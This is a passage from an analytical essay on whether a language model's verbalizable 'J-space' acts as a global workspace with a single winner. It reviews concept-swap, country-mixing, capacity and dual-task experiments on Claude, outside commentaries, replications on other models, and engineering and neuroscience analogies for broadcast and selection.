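To test for broadcast, the researchers changed one representation and then asked the model several questions that depended on it. They measured the strengths of "France" and "China" in the residual stream and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. They made the same swap at every position across a band of middle layers, whatever the question. When asked about the capital, language and continent of France, the model gave the answers for China.

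Anthropic also lists the national currency among the facts Claude can recall from a single "France" representation. In a related test with a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer about the pre-euro currency from the peseta to the franc.

These results support premise 1 of the argument for a single winner, that every consumer receives the same message, at least for the processes that answer such questions. However, the full test gave uneven results across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside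 the J-space, or its number concepts may not line up with the vectors for number words.

The swap had no effect on some processes. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that the Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

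The model's report differs from its behavior, which is an artificial case of the divergence described in premise 4. The J-space contained a clear winner, "French", but a winner can coordinate only the consumers that use the broadcast, and fluent writing did not depend on it.

The model's weights provide separate evidence that many components use the J-space. In the middle layers, the blocks of neurons amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads (components that move information between positions) that best preserved and amplified J-space contents. When they switched those heads off, the share of trials in which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The model's most probable next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched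 off random heads.

### Mixing two countries

The swaps always replaced one content with another. To find out whether two rivals could share the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a country name that was partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of two word embeddings:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

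The mixed word is country B at α = 0 and country A at α = 1. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1 each time, and recorded the residual stream at the mixed word in every layer.

Their first measurement did not use the J-lens. For each layer, they drew a line from the activity for pure B to the activity for pure A and calculated how far along it the activity for the mixture lay:

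share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Suppose the two countries have directions of length 1 at right angles, with strengths a and b, and the rest of the activity stays the same. The formula then reduces to (1 + a − b)/2, which gives these values:

| What the vector contains | a | b | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
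| An even blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both at full strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A share of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret, but a share near 0 or 1 means that one country is much stronger than the other.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. If the share followed the mixture exactly, α would have to rise by 0.8 to take it from 10 to 90 per cent. The rise actually needed fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. It was somewhat smaller for the J-space part of the activity than for the rest, and reached its minimum at an earlier layer.

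The lens readings changed in the same region. In the first layers, neither country ranked highly. A few layers later, one of them appeared when the input was clear but not when it was ambiguous. By layer 38, one appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

As with the barely audible sounds in the human experiments, an average near 0.5 could come from trials that were all near 0.5 or from a mix of trials near 0 and near 1. To distinguish these, the researchers chose the most ambiguous value of α for each pair of countries and examined every trial separately. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into two groups near 0 and 1, with few in between, while many of the shares for the rest of the activity were still near 0.5. Slightly later in the model, those had split too.

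So for these inputs the J-space doesn't keep a blend of rivals. This supports the claim that a broadcast doesn't blend contents, but it doesn't test whether a single content is all-or-none, because the experiment never fades country A to nothing by itself. Lowering country A's strength always raises country B's.

### Rivals in ordinary prompts

Another experiment tested rival plans without an artificial mixture. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the J-space. When the researchers swapped the two strategies inside the model, its answer flipped. The rivals didn't coexist here, although the decision was easy and there was no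 tie to break.

The results looked different when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently keep track of how many characters were in each line of a text. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A line cannot have both 40 and 41 characters, so rival counts appeared in the same readout.

These numbers may not all be separate contents. If the vector for 41 is similar to the vector for 40, a strong "40" will also raise the score for 41. Alternatively, the model may have only a rough count, and the spread of numbers reflects its uncertainty. Switching each number off separately and checking whether the model's answer changed could help decide between these explanations.

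When the model chooses one answer, the J-space also seems to preserve some information about how close the others came. When the model had to name a sport, a country or another kind of thing, the order of ten candidates in the lens closely matched their order in the model's final scores. This does not show that all ten candidates were active at once, because the lens gives every word a score, including words that are not present in the J-space.

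### Ignition or error correction?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the study and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first draft of their reply, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown the sudden, competitive, all-or-none entry that they expect of a workspace. Anthropic then added the experiment with mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache now accept that the J-space moves quickly to one of the possibilities, but still describe ignition as not fully demonstrated.

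They had proposed testing a single content by showing a model the same picture at different levels of contrast. If the J-space works like the human workspace, the picture's content should appear there abruptly at some level of contrast, while activity in earlier layers increases steadily. A mixture of two countries cannot replace this test, because it contains a strong signal at every value of α.

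Dehaene and Naccache also wanted to see the same borderline stimulus produce different outcomes on different runs. In people, random variation in the brain can cause this. In the experiment, however, the two groups of outcomes came from different sentences. The model adds no random noise while it processes a sentence, so a given sentence and mixture should always lead to the same country. Each sentence seems to have its own tipping point, perhaps because some countries are more likely holiday destinations than others.

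Many small steps can also turn a mixture into a clear winner by the middle of the network, without a single moment of ignition. If each layer changes a content's share s to 3s² − 2s³, shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay the same and every other share moves towards the nearer end. A share of 0.6 becomes 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 over five layers. Brains may do something similar over time by repeatedly sending activity round a loop. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that depth in a transformer could play this role, but they say it is unclear whether the competition they observed matches ignition in the brain.

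Others have described the result more confidently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, calls the transitions "ignition-like and all-or-none". It adds that because they happen within a single pass through the network, they don't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes a way to measure such transitions so that researchers can compare different kinds of network.

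The jump could also be a form of error correction. During training, the model receives one token at each position, never a mixture of two, so it may have learned to remove small deviations from a familiar word as noise. An even mixture of France and China would then become whichever country it was closer to. The mixed word embeddings that Wu and colleagues tested also collapsed towards the stronger word, but the rival answers that Xiong and colleagues' models computed themselves survived to the output.

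Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation. Janiak and others found that as the input moves gradually from one point to another, activity in the middle layers stays almost constant and then changes at a sharp boundary. If trained networks generally behave this way, the jump is weaker evidence of anything specific to the J-space. Activity outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later.

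So the experiment shows that the model resolves this kind of conflict, but not why. It doesn't test whether a lasting mixture would have led the model's processes in different directions, as the argument for a single winner requires. An experimenter could learn more by using words that are ambiguous in ordinary text. In "She flew to Georgia last week", for example, "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state, and the model is familiar with both. If the J-space settled on one meaning in such sentences too, error correction would be a less convincing explanation.

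### How many contents fit

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of the J-space by rebuilding the residual stream from J-lens vectors. They kept adding vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers this typically took about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Most of the information in the residual stream is therefore outside the J-space.

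Twenty-five vectors do not necessarily represent 25 ideas. In one test, the model read lists of 80 words, and after each word the researchers counted how many words from the list were among the top 25 in the lens. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present in at least one of the middle layers, but only one or two were present in a single layer. Older words dropped out as the model read new ones.

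Lists with a single theme gave a very different result. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few words from a category, nearly all 80 words on the list had appeared in some layer, including those the model had not read yet. It cannot have been remembering those words, so it had apparently recognised the category and was representing it with many of its members.

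When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour word removed most of the animals from the workspace. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category entered at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words after the next block began. If one content is whatever enters and leaves together, a category of 80 animals is closer to one content than to 80. This is the best support for Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that the many active words may form a single state of mind.

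But six unrelated words do not enter and leave together, so they count as separate contents. Whether the J-space can hold more than one content at once therefore depends on what counts as a moment. The limit in this test is one or two if a moment is a single layer, and about six if it is the model's whole pass through its middle layers.

The list test may also underestimate how much the J-space can hold. The model only had to read the lists, so it did not need to keep earlier words available. It could also use attention to look back at any earlier word, which people cannot do when they try to remember a list.

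Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the estimate of 25 is too high, but it could also be too low. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, note in their own commentary that the J-lens can find only concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black", for example. If the model's real workspace contains many concepts without a token of their own, the J-lens will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

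Whichever number is right, compatible contents clearly can share the residual stream. In another of the commentaries, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts at once, because any of them might be relevant later in the text. Baars gave much the same reason for broadcasting information throughout the system.

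### Two tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to concentrate on two things while it copied an unrelated sentence. In one condition, it had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, and in the other, it had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. For every word or part of a word it copied, they checked whether each topic was among the top ten words in the lens.

The table shows how often the second topic was present when the first was. For comparison, it also gives the same rate for readings the researchers paired from separate prompts, where the model had only one of the two topics to think about.

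| Topics | Together in one prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and the answer to a calculation | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts shared positions about as often as expected by chance. In one example, words for citrus fruits and farm animals alternated in the ranking at a single position. The concept and the answer mostly appeared at different positions. The lens showed the fruit at "ook", part of the word "crookedly", and the answer at "on".

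When the model did both tasks, each topic still usually appeared in the lens somewhere in the copied sentence. The largest drop was for the answer to the calculation, which reached the top five in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only task. These figures measure whether the answer appeared in the lens, not whether the model could have given it correctly if asked.

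Counting only the top ten words could explain part of the separation. In an earlier test, the same calculation brought up "arithmetic", "math", "nine", "seven", "answer" and "equals", although not all in the same layer. Several such words could push "orange" out of the top ten without making it weaker. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fruits and the farm animals also came with related words and still shared positions freely.

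These results do not fit either of the main explanations for why a workspace should exclude contents. Citrus fruits and the number seven do not contradict each other, yet they could not share a position. Citrus fruits and farm animals could share one, which should not happen if every content automatically suppresses every other. The pattern suggests that a calculation in progress needs something that merely thinking about a concept does not. The tone and the letter in Marti and colleagues' experiment also interfered with each other although they were compatible.

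### A set, a stream or a workspace

All these tests assume that the J-space is one thing. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think the study gives strong evidence for the weaker claim that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. To form what they call a stream, these representations would also need to be integrated. For instance, they might compete for entry through a shared mechanism, with the current contents influencing what enters next. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also connect specialised modules that work in parallel, and nobody has shown that Claude has such modules.

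They illustrate the difference with a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two groups might have little influence on each other and affect the model's reasoning in different ways. Both would show up in the J-lens, because it picks out anything that makes the model more likely to say a word. The wide influence of J-lens vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Since the method selects directions that affect the model's output, one would expect them to have large effects inside the model as well.

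This matters for whether a broadcast needs a single winner, because if Claude has only a set, each consumer might use its own part of it. The consumers would then share no common message that could be mixed or pure, and a conflict in one part might never reach the consumers that use another.

Butlin and his co-authors find suggestive but not conclusive signs of a stream. The J-space seems to have a limited capacity, each step of a calculation influences the next, and some attention heads preferentially carry J-space contents. The displacement of animals by colours also looks like competition for entry, but the same thing would happen if the model worked out the current topic afresh at each position from the most recent words.

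Another problem is that the J-lens produces an unstructured list of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. If "rope" and "snake" both appeared, we couldn't tell from the list alone whether the model was representing two objects or one object that might be either. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) addresses this by testing how the J-space of one Qwen model and two Gemma models handles concepts and the roles they fill.

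### Repeating the experiments on other models

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They built a J-lens from only 25 passages of text. Swapping J-lens vectors changed what the model reported, as it had in Claude, but only weakly. Instructions to think about something also affected the J-space to some extent. The middle layers formed a distinct region, but it was less clean than in Claude and seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

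Their results for reasoning were mixed. The lens revealed the hidden steps in prompts that involved translation or spelling mistakes. On questions that needed two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step before it. That may be because "France" and "Paris" are closely related in the model, in which case the swap is weak evidence about reasoning. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this could be due to the experimenters' mistakes or a weaker model.

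Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace, and he is less sure about the details of its structure. The experiments he lists as replicated do not include those with mixed countries or lists of words, which matter most for the question of a single winner.

Other researchers have applied the J-lens to different kinds of network. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In one example, a model wrote about a boot hitting a sphere and avoided the word "ball". In a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the work to Mamba models,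 which carry information forward in a recurrent state.

The lens itself has also drawn criticism. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for most of the effects that the J-lens averages, so including the rest adds noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the lens works with single tokens and is informative mainly in the middle layers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tries to fix the single-token limit by using a set of directions for each concept.

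The blank early layers could be partly an artefact of the method. Blank and colleagues have since developed a variant, the R-lens, that reads early layers more cleanly. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, it reveals some intermediate concepts earlier than the J-lens. But *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found no improvement in the early layers for its task. If the workspace begins earlier than layer 38, Claude may have settled on a country after the workspace began rather than at its start. The sharpening of the mixtures would still be real, because Gurnee and colleagues first measured it without the lens.

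Nanda, Blank and Bhatia also report a preliminary finding about ambiguity in ordinary text. When Qwen was working out the context of an ambiguous sentence, the lens showed Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and these seemed to affect how the model processed the sentence. If the finding holds up, a model can represent the fact that something is unclear as a content of its own, like the message "probably a rope".

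## Selecting before or after the broadcast

According to premise 5, choosing one rival before the broadcast is either the only way to keep the consumers in agreement or the most efficient way. It isn't the only way, because consumers that follow the same rule can agree without it. Whether it is the most efficient depends on the resources the alternatives need. Communications engineers have long had to make such comparisons, because radio bands and shared wires also have many senders and many receivers.

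### Four ways to share a channel

Many cars connect their electronic parts with a shared wire called a CAN bus, on which every device receives every message. If two devices start sending at once, a procedure called arbitration lets one through. Each message begins with a priority number in binary, and the wire carries a 0 whenever any device sends a 0. Suppose a brake warning begins with 0010 and a radio message with 0110. At the second digit, the brake device sends 0 and the radio sends 1, so the wire carries 0. The radio detects the mismatch and stops, and the brake warning continues undamaged. Eleven digits can rank 2,048 kinds of message, and each extra digit doubles that number.

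Senders can also take turns. In GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system, up to eight phones share a frequency, and each transmits in its own slot of a repeating cycle. Taking turns requires a common clock, and a consumer that compares two contents also has to store the earlier one until the later one arrives.

Addressed messages go only to named receivers. Sending five contents to ten consumers can take 50 deliveries, and a new consumer must be added to every relevant sender's list. The bigger difficulty for a workspace is that the sender must know who needs the message. Baars argued for broadcasting on the grounds that nobody can know this in advance.

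Many third-generation phone networks used code division, in which everyone sends at once and the receivers separate the messages. Suppose "rope" has the code (1, 1) and a strength of 0.6, while "snake" has the code (1, −1) and a strength of 0.4. The channel carries 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. To read a content, a receiver multiplies these two numbers by that content's code, adds the results and halves the total. This gives (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for the rope and (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 for the snake. This is the same readout as the dot product, but spread over time instead of across neurons.

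Code division saves no time here, because two values still take two steps. Codes that overlap slightly can fit in more senders, but strong senders may then drown out weak ones. If two codes overlap by 0.1, a sender of strength 20 adds 2 to the reading for a sender of strength 1. Phone networks prevent this by adjusting each phone's power hundreds of times a second. A workspace with overlapping contents might need a similar control to keep intense alarm from adding to the readings for other contents.

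| Method | What senders need | What consumers need | Cost of more consumers | Cost of more contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Priorities on one scale | The common code | Very little | Losers wait longer |
| Taking turns | A clock and a slot | A clock, and memory for comparisons | Very little | A longer cycle |
| Addresses | A list of who needs what | The common code | More deliveries and longer lists | More deliveries |
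| Separate codes | A code and a controlled strength | The code of every content they use | More codes to learn | Longer codes or more crosstalk |

Arbitration requires little of the consumers, which favours premise 5. But on a CAN bus, it only decides the order of the messages. If the radio's message loses to a brake warning, the radio tries to send it again afterwards, and the message is still true. A workspace that broadcasts "rope" and drops "snake" is instead choosing between rival interpretations and discarding one. The comparison with engineering therefore supports sending one message at a time more than it supports choosing between rivals.

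### Letting each consumer choose

A consumer can also select for itself by reading only part of what it receives, as attention does in a transformer. An attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from each position it can read. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head receives a weighted average of the information at those positions. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. One head could take mostly "snake" from a text while another took mostly "rope", and both would remain available to other heads. But if the scores tied, a head would receive an even average, so selection by the consumer doesn't always prevent a blend.

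Brain areas may also respond selectively to each other's activity. João Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), compared activity in two visual areas, V1 and V2. Fluctuations in V2 were related to only a small subset of V1's activity patterns, which Semedo called a communication subspace. For example, an area that adds up the activity of two neurons will register a rise in both, but not a rise in one and an equal fall in the other, however large. Emily Durham, describing a 2019 paper by Semedo and colleagues for Carnegie Mellon University, calls the subspace a bottleneck that only certain types of information fit through. A circuit theory in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces this pattern, with a small shared subspace and a larger private one.

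The patterns related to V2 were not the largest fluctuations that V1's neurons shared, so the strongest activity in one area isn't necessarily what another area reads. But a correlation between two early visual areas doesn't show that one influences the other, or that anything similar happens in a workspace. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* (Javadzadeh and Hofer, 2022) tested for influence by briefly silencing one visual area in mice while recording from another. Each area affected changing groups of neurons in the other within 100 milliseconds, and the effects depended on context. So consumers in a brain may not have the fixed readout that caused the crosstalk in the Stroop network.

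Selection can also happen earlier. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports that rats' auditory cortex selects the relevant stimulus before the information reaches the prefrontal cortex. This is evidence that a filter acts before any workspace in the prefrontal cortex. But filtering out task-irrelevant information is different from choosing between two interpretations of the same object.

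*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) combines selection by senders with selection by readers. Specialised modules compete to write into a few memory slots, and each module then reads from the slots using its own query. The researchers limit writing "to maintain coherence", and a limited workspace also reduces computation. Comparing 100 modules with one another takes 10,000 comparisons, while using five slots takes 500 to write and 500 to read. The reduction comes from having few slots, and five or ten slots would achieve most of the reduction that one would.

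### Choosing at the point of action

Shanahan's observation that a body can't move in two directions at once is a reason to choose before the muscles act, but that choice could come long after a broadcast. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, evolved as a central switch to resolve conflicts between systems that need the same limited resource. A central switch can also save wiring. If 100 competitors each inhibited all the others directly, they would need 9,900 connections. With one connection from each competitor to the switch and one back, they would need only 200.

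*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* lists three requirements for such a mechanism. Other things being equal, it should favour the most strongly supported program of action, allow only one program to run at a time, and prevent the losing programs from distorting it. Workspace theorists say much the same about the broadcast. If the basal ganglia select movements this way, the walker's workspace could carry both "rope" and "snake" without making the legs do two things at once. But Redgrave and colleagues say that the switch allocates cognitive resources as well as motor ones, and access to the workspace could be one of those cognitive resources.

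In 2007 the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed that the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel, which compete as evidence arrives. Some recent evidence comes from *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*. People took longer to start reaching when choosing between two targets than when there was only one, but they were better at stopping. Both results make sense if rival plans weaken each other and so stay further from the threshold for movement. But the slower start alone might explain the better stopping, because it leaves more time for the stop signal to take effect. The plans could also come directly from visual areas, in which case they would be weak evidence about what a workspace carries.

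A language model commits at a comparable point when it chooses a word. The earlier layers don't have to settle on a single word before this step, although they do settle some conflicts, such as the mixed countries in Claude. The choice comes at the end of the computation that produced it but before the computation at all later positions, which can use the chosen word.

### Agreement before any movement

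A defender of early selection can reply that planning, memory and speech often have to work together before anyone moves. The walker might stand still while planning a detour and discussing it with a companion. If the plan assumes a snake but memory records a rope, the walker may later be unable to explain the detour.

Keeping every possibility open also makes planning harder. Ten uncertain facts with two possibilities each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, while a planner that settles all ten has only one to consider. This is a good reason for early selection that has nothing to do with muscles. But the selection can be provisional. A workspace could broadcast "suppose it's a snake", let every consumer work out the consequences, and then do the same for the rope. It would carry one content at a time without deciding which was true. The consumers would have to mark their results as conditional,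 so that memory didn't store an imagined snake as a real one.

Another reply is that a pure message is easier for new consumers to use than a mixture. Goyal and colleagues say that cooperating modules need a common language, and they count the ease of adding modules as an advantage of modular systems. In the two-neuron example, the snake vector was (0.6, 0.8) and the rope vector was (0.8, −0.6). A new consumer could look only at the second number and respond "snake" if it is positive and "rope" if it is negative. This works well for pure messages, but for a mixture of 0.6 rope and 0.4 snake, the second number is −0.36 + 0.32 = −0.04, so a little noise could reverse the response. A consumer that had learned both vectors would read the weights 0.6 and 0.4 correctly.

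A single winner therefore lets new consumers use cruder readouts. They still have to learn what each pattern means, which may be most of the work of reading the broadcast when the workspace has thousands of possible contents.

### What an early choice costs

Choosing can take a long time when the candidates are nearly equal. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no physical device can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from a donkey that starves between two bales of hay. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. If its later position depends continuously on where it started, then for any given time, there must be some starting points that leave it still between the bales. Random jolts don't remove the problem, because they can push the donkey towards the balance point as well as away from it.

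Suppose the stronger content's lead multiplies by e, about 2.72, every 50 milliseconds, and the workspace broadcasts the winner when the lead reaches 1. The time this takes is

t = 50 ln(1/D) milliseconds

where D is the lead at the start. A lead of 0.2 takes 80 milliseconds, and a lead of 0.001 takes 345. If starting leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one contest in 1,000 lasts longer than 345 milliseconds, and one in a million lasts longer than 691. Lamport likewise notes that in well-designed circuits the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. Long delays are therefore rare, but a walker moving at 1.4 metres a second covers about half a metre in 345 milliseconds.

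There is some evidence of this in people. Lamport's note on *Buridan's Principle* describes a psychologist whose formula for choice times rose to infinity at an exact tie and fitted the experimental data perfectly. But the psychologist didn't mention the infinity and drew a finite curve.

Leaving the choice to the consumers doesn't avoid the problem, since each may face a near-tie of its own. Lamport's main example from computing favours an early choice. In a computer that represents 0 as zero volts and 1 as five volts, an undecided circuit can put out 2.5 volts, which some circuits may read as 0 and others as 1. This is the divergence that premise 4 describes. Engineers make such divergence very unlikely by giving the circuit extra time to settle before the computer uses the result. The risk of divergence is a strong reason to settle before broadcasting when consumers can read only 0s and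 1s. A consumer built to read intermediate voltages would not have this problem.

Waiting for a winner can also withhold useful information. Lamport imagines a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on the left or the right. At a constant speed, some starting positions lead to a crash. The driver can avoid this by slowing down according to how close the car will come to the tree, and stopping if necessary. Braking this way requires a graded signal before the driver has settled on a side. A workspace that broadcast nothing until it had a winner could not provide that signal, though it could treat "undecided" as a content and broadcast that.

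An early choice is also harder to correct. Suppose a shape has a 60 per cent chance of being a rope and a 40 per cent chance of being a snake, and then it moves in a way that is ten times as likely for a snake as for a rope. The odds shift from 6:4 for the rope to 40:6 for the snake, so the chance of a snake is now about 87 per cent. Consumers that had received only "rope" and treated it as certain would still put the chance of a snake at zero, because ten times zero is zero. They would remain wrong until the workspace broadcast a new winner.

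### Systems built with a workspace

Several designs for AI systems broadcast a winner. In Shang (2026), *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, one language-model agent proposes several thoughts, another scores each from −5 to +5, and a third picks one "winning thought" per cycle. The winner goes into a shared memory that all the agents can see. This memory also contains earlier winners, so the agents receive one new thought at a time but can see many at once. Shang reports no experiments, so the paper gives no evidence that one winner works better than several.

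The Conscious Turing Machine, a theoretical model by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, is stricter. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes how pairs of messages compete in successive rounds until one remains, and the workspace holds only that one. With 1,024 processors, this takes ten rounds. In *Cognibit* (2026), the module with the highest salience score broadcasts its content, but if no score reaches 0.7, the system tries to form a coalition from the top three. By contrast, an agent in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) joins the contents of all its workspace slots into one vector, and another network uses that vector to score possible actions.

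Goyal and colleagues compared versions of their network on tracking objects in videos. One version let every position in the network contribute to the workspace by degrees, and another admitted only the top five. These scored 71.3 and 71.1 per cent, a difference too small to favour either. They also varied the number of slots in a task with bouncing balls and measured how well the network kept the balls apart, where 1 is perfect. Two slots scored 0.15, five scored 0.92 and ten scored 0.35, so a limited workspace helped, but the best limit was well above one.

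*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) came closer to testing competition itself. It uses a small language model that answers questions such as "Where is the football?" One module can read who holds each object, and another can read where each person is. The modules' messages compete for weight, and every module receives the weighted mixture. The second module uses the holder's name in the mixture to look up that person's location in its own memory.

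He and Wu then trained versions without competition, giving equal weight to each of the four modules and to an empty option. These models answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, compared with 2,006 for models that learned the weights. In an earlier set of models that learned the weights, the module with the needed fact received about 96 to 99 per cent of the weight on average at the step they examined. Learning the weights therefore produced something close to a single winner, but models without one answered almost as well.

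Training also affected which module worked out the answer. In another pair of models, the sending module could read both kinds of fact. One model learned to send the final location, while the other sent information that the receiver combined with its own memory. Each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly. Their training differed only in whether the receiver's records of the answer were reliable. This suggests that the sender should settle a question when it has better information than the receiver, and leave it to the receiver when the receiver has better information. On the path, vision has the best evidence about the shape, but movement may have better information about how much harm a wrong step would do.

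The messages in these models were complementary, since a person can hold a football and be in the kitchen at the same time. He and Wu also trained a version in which three receivers used one message to look up a person's location, colour and access rights. When they swapped in a message from another input, all three receivers gave answers that matched the new message in 84 per cent of cases. One plain message can serve receivers with different tasks. But these receivers were answering different questions, so they never had to choose the same side of a conflict.
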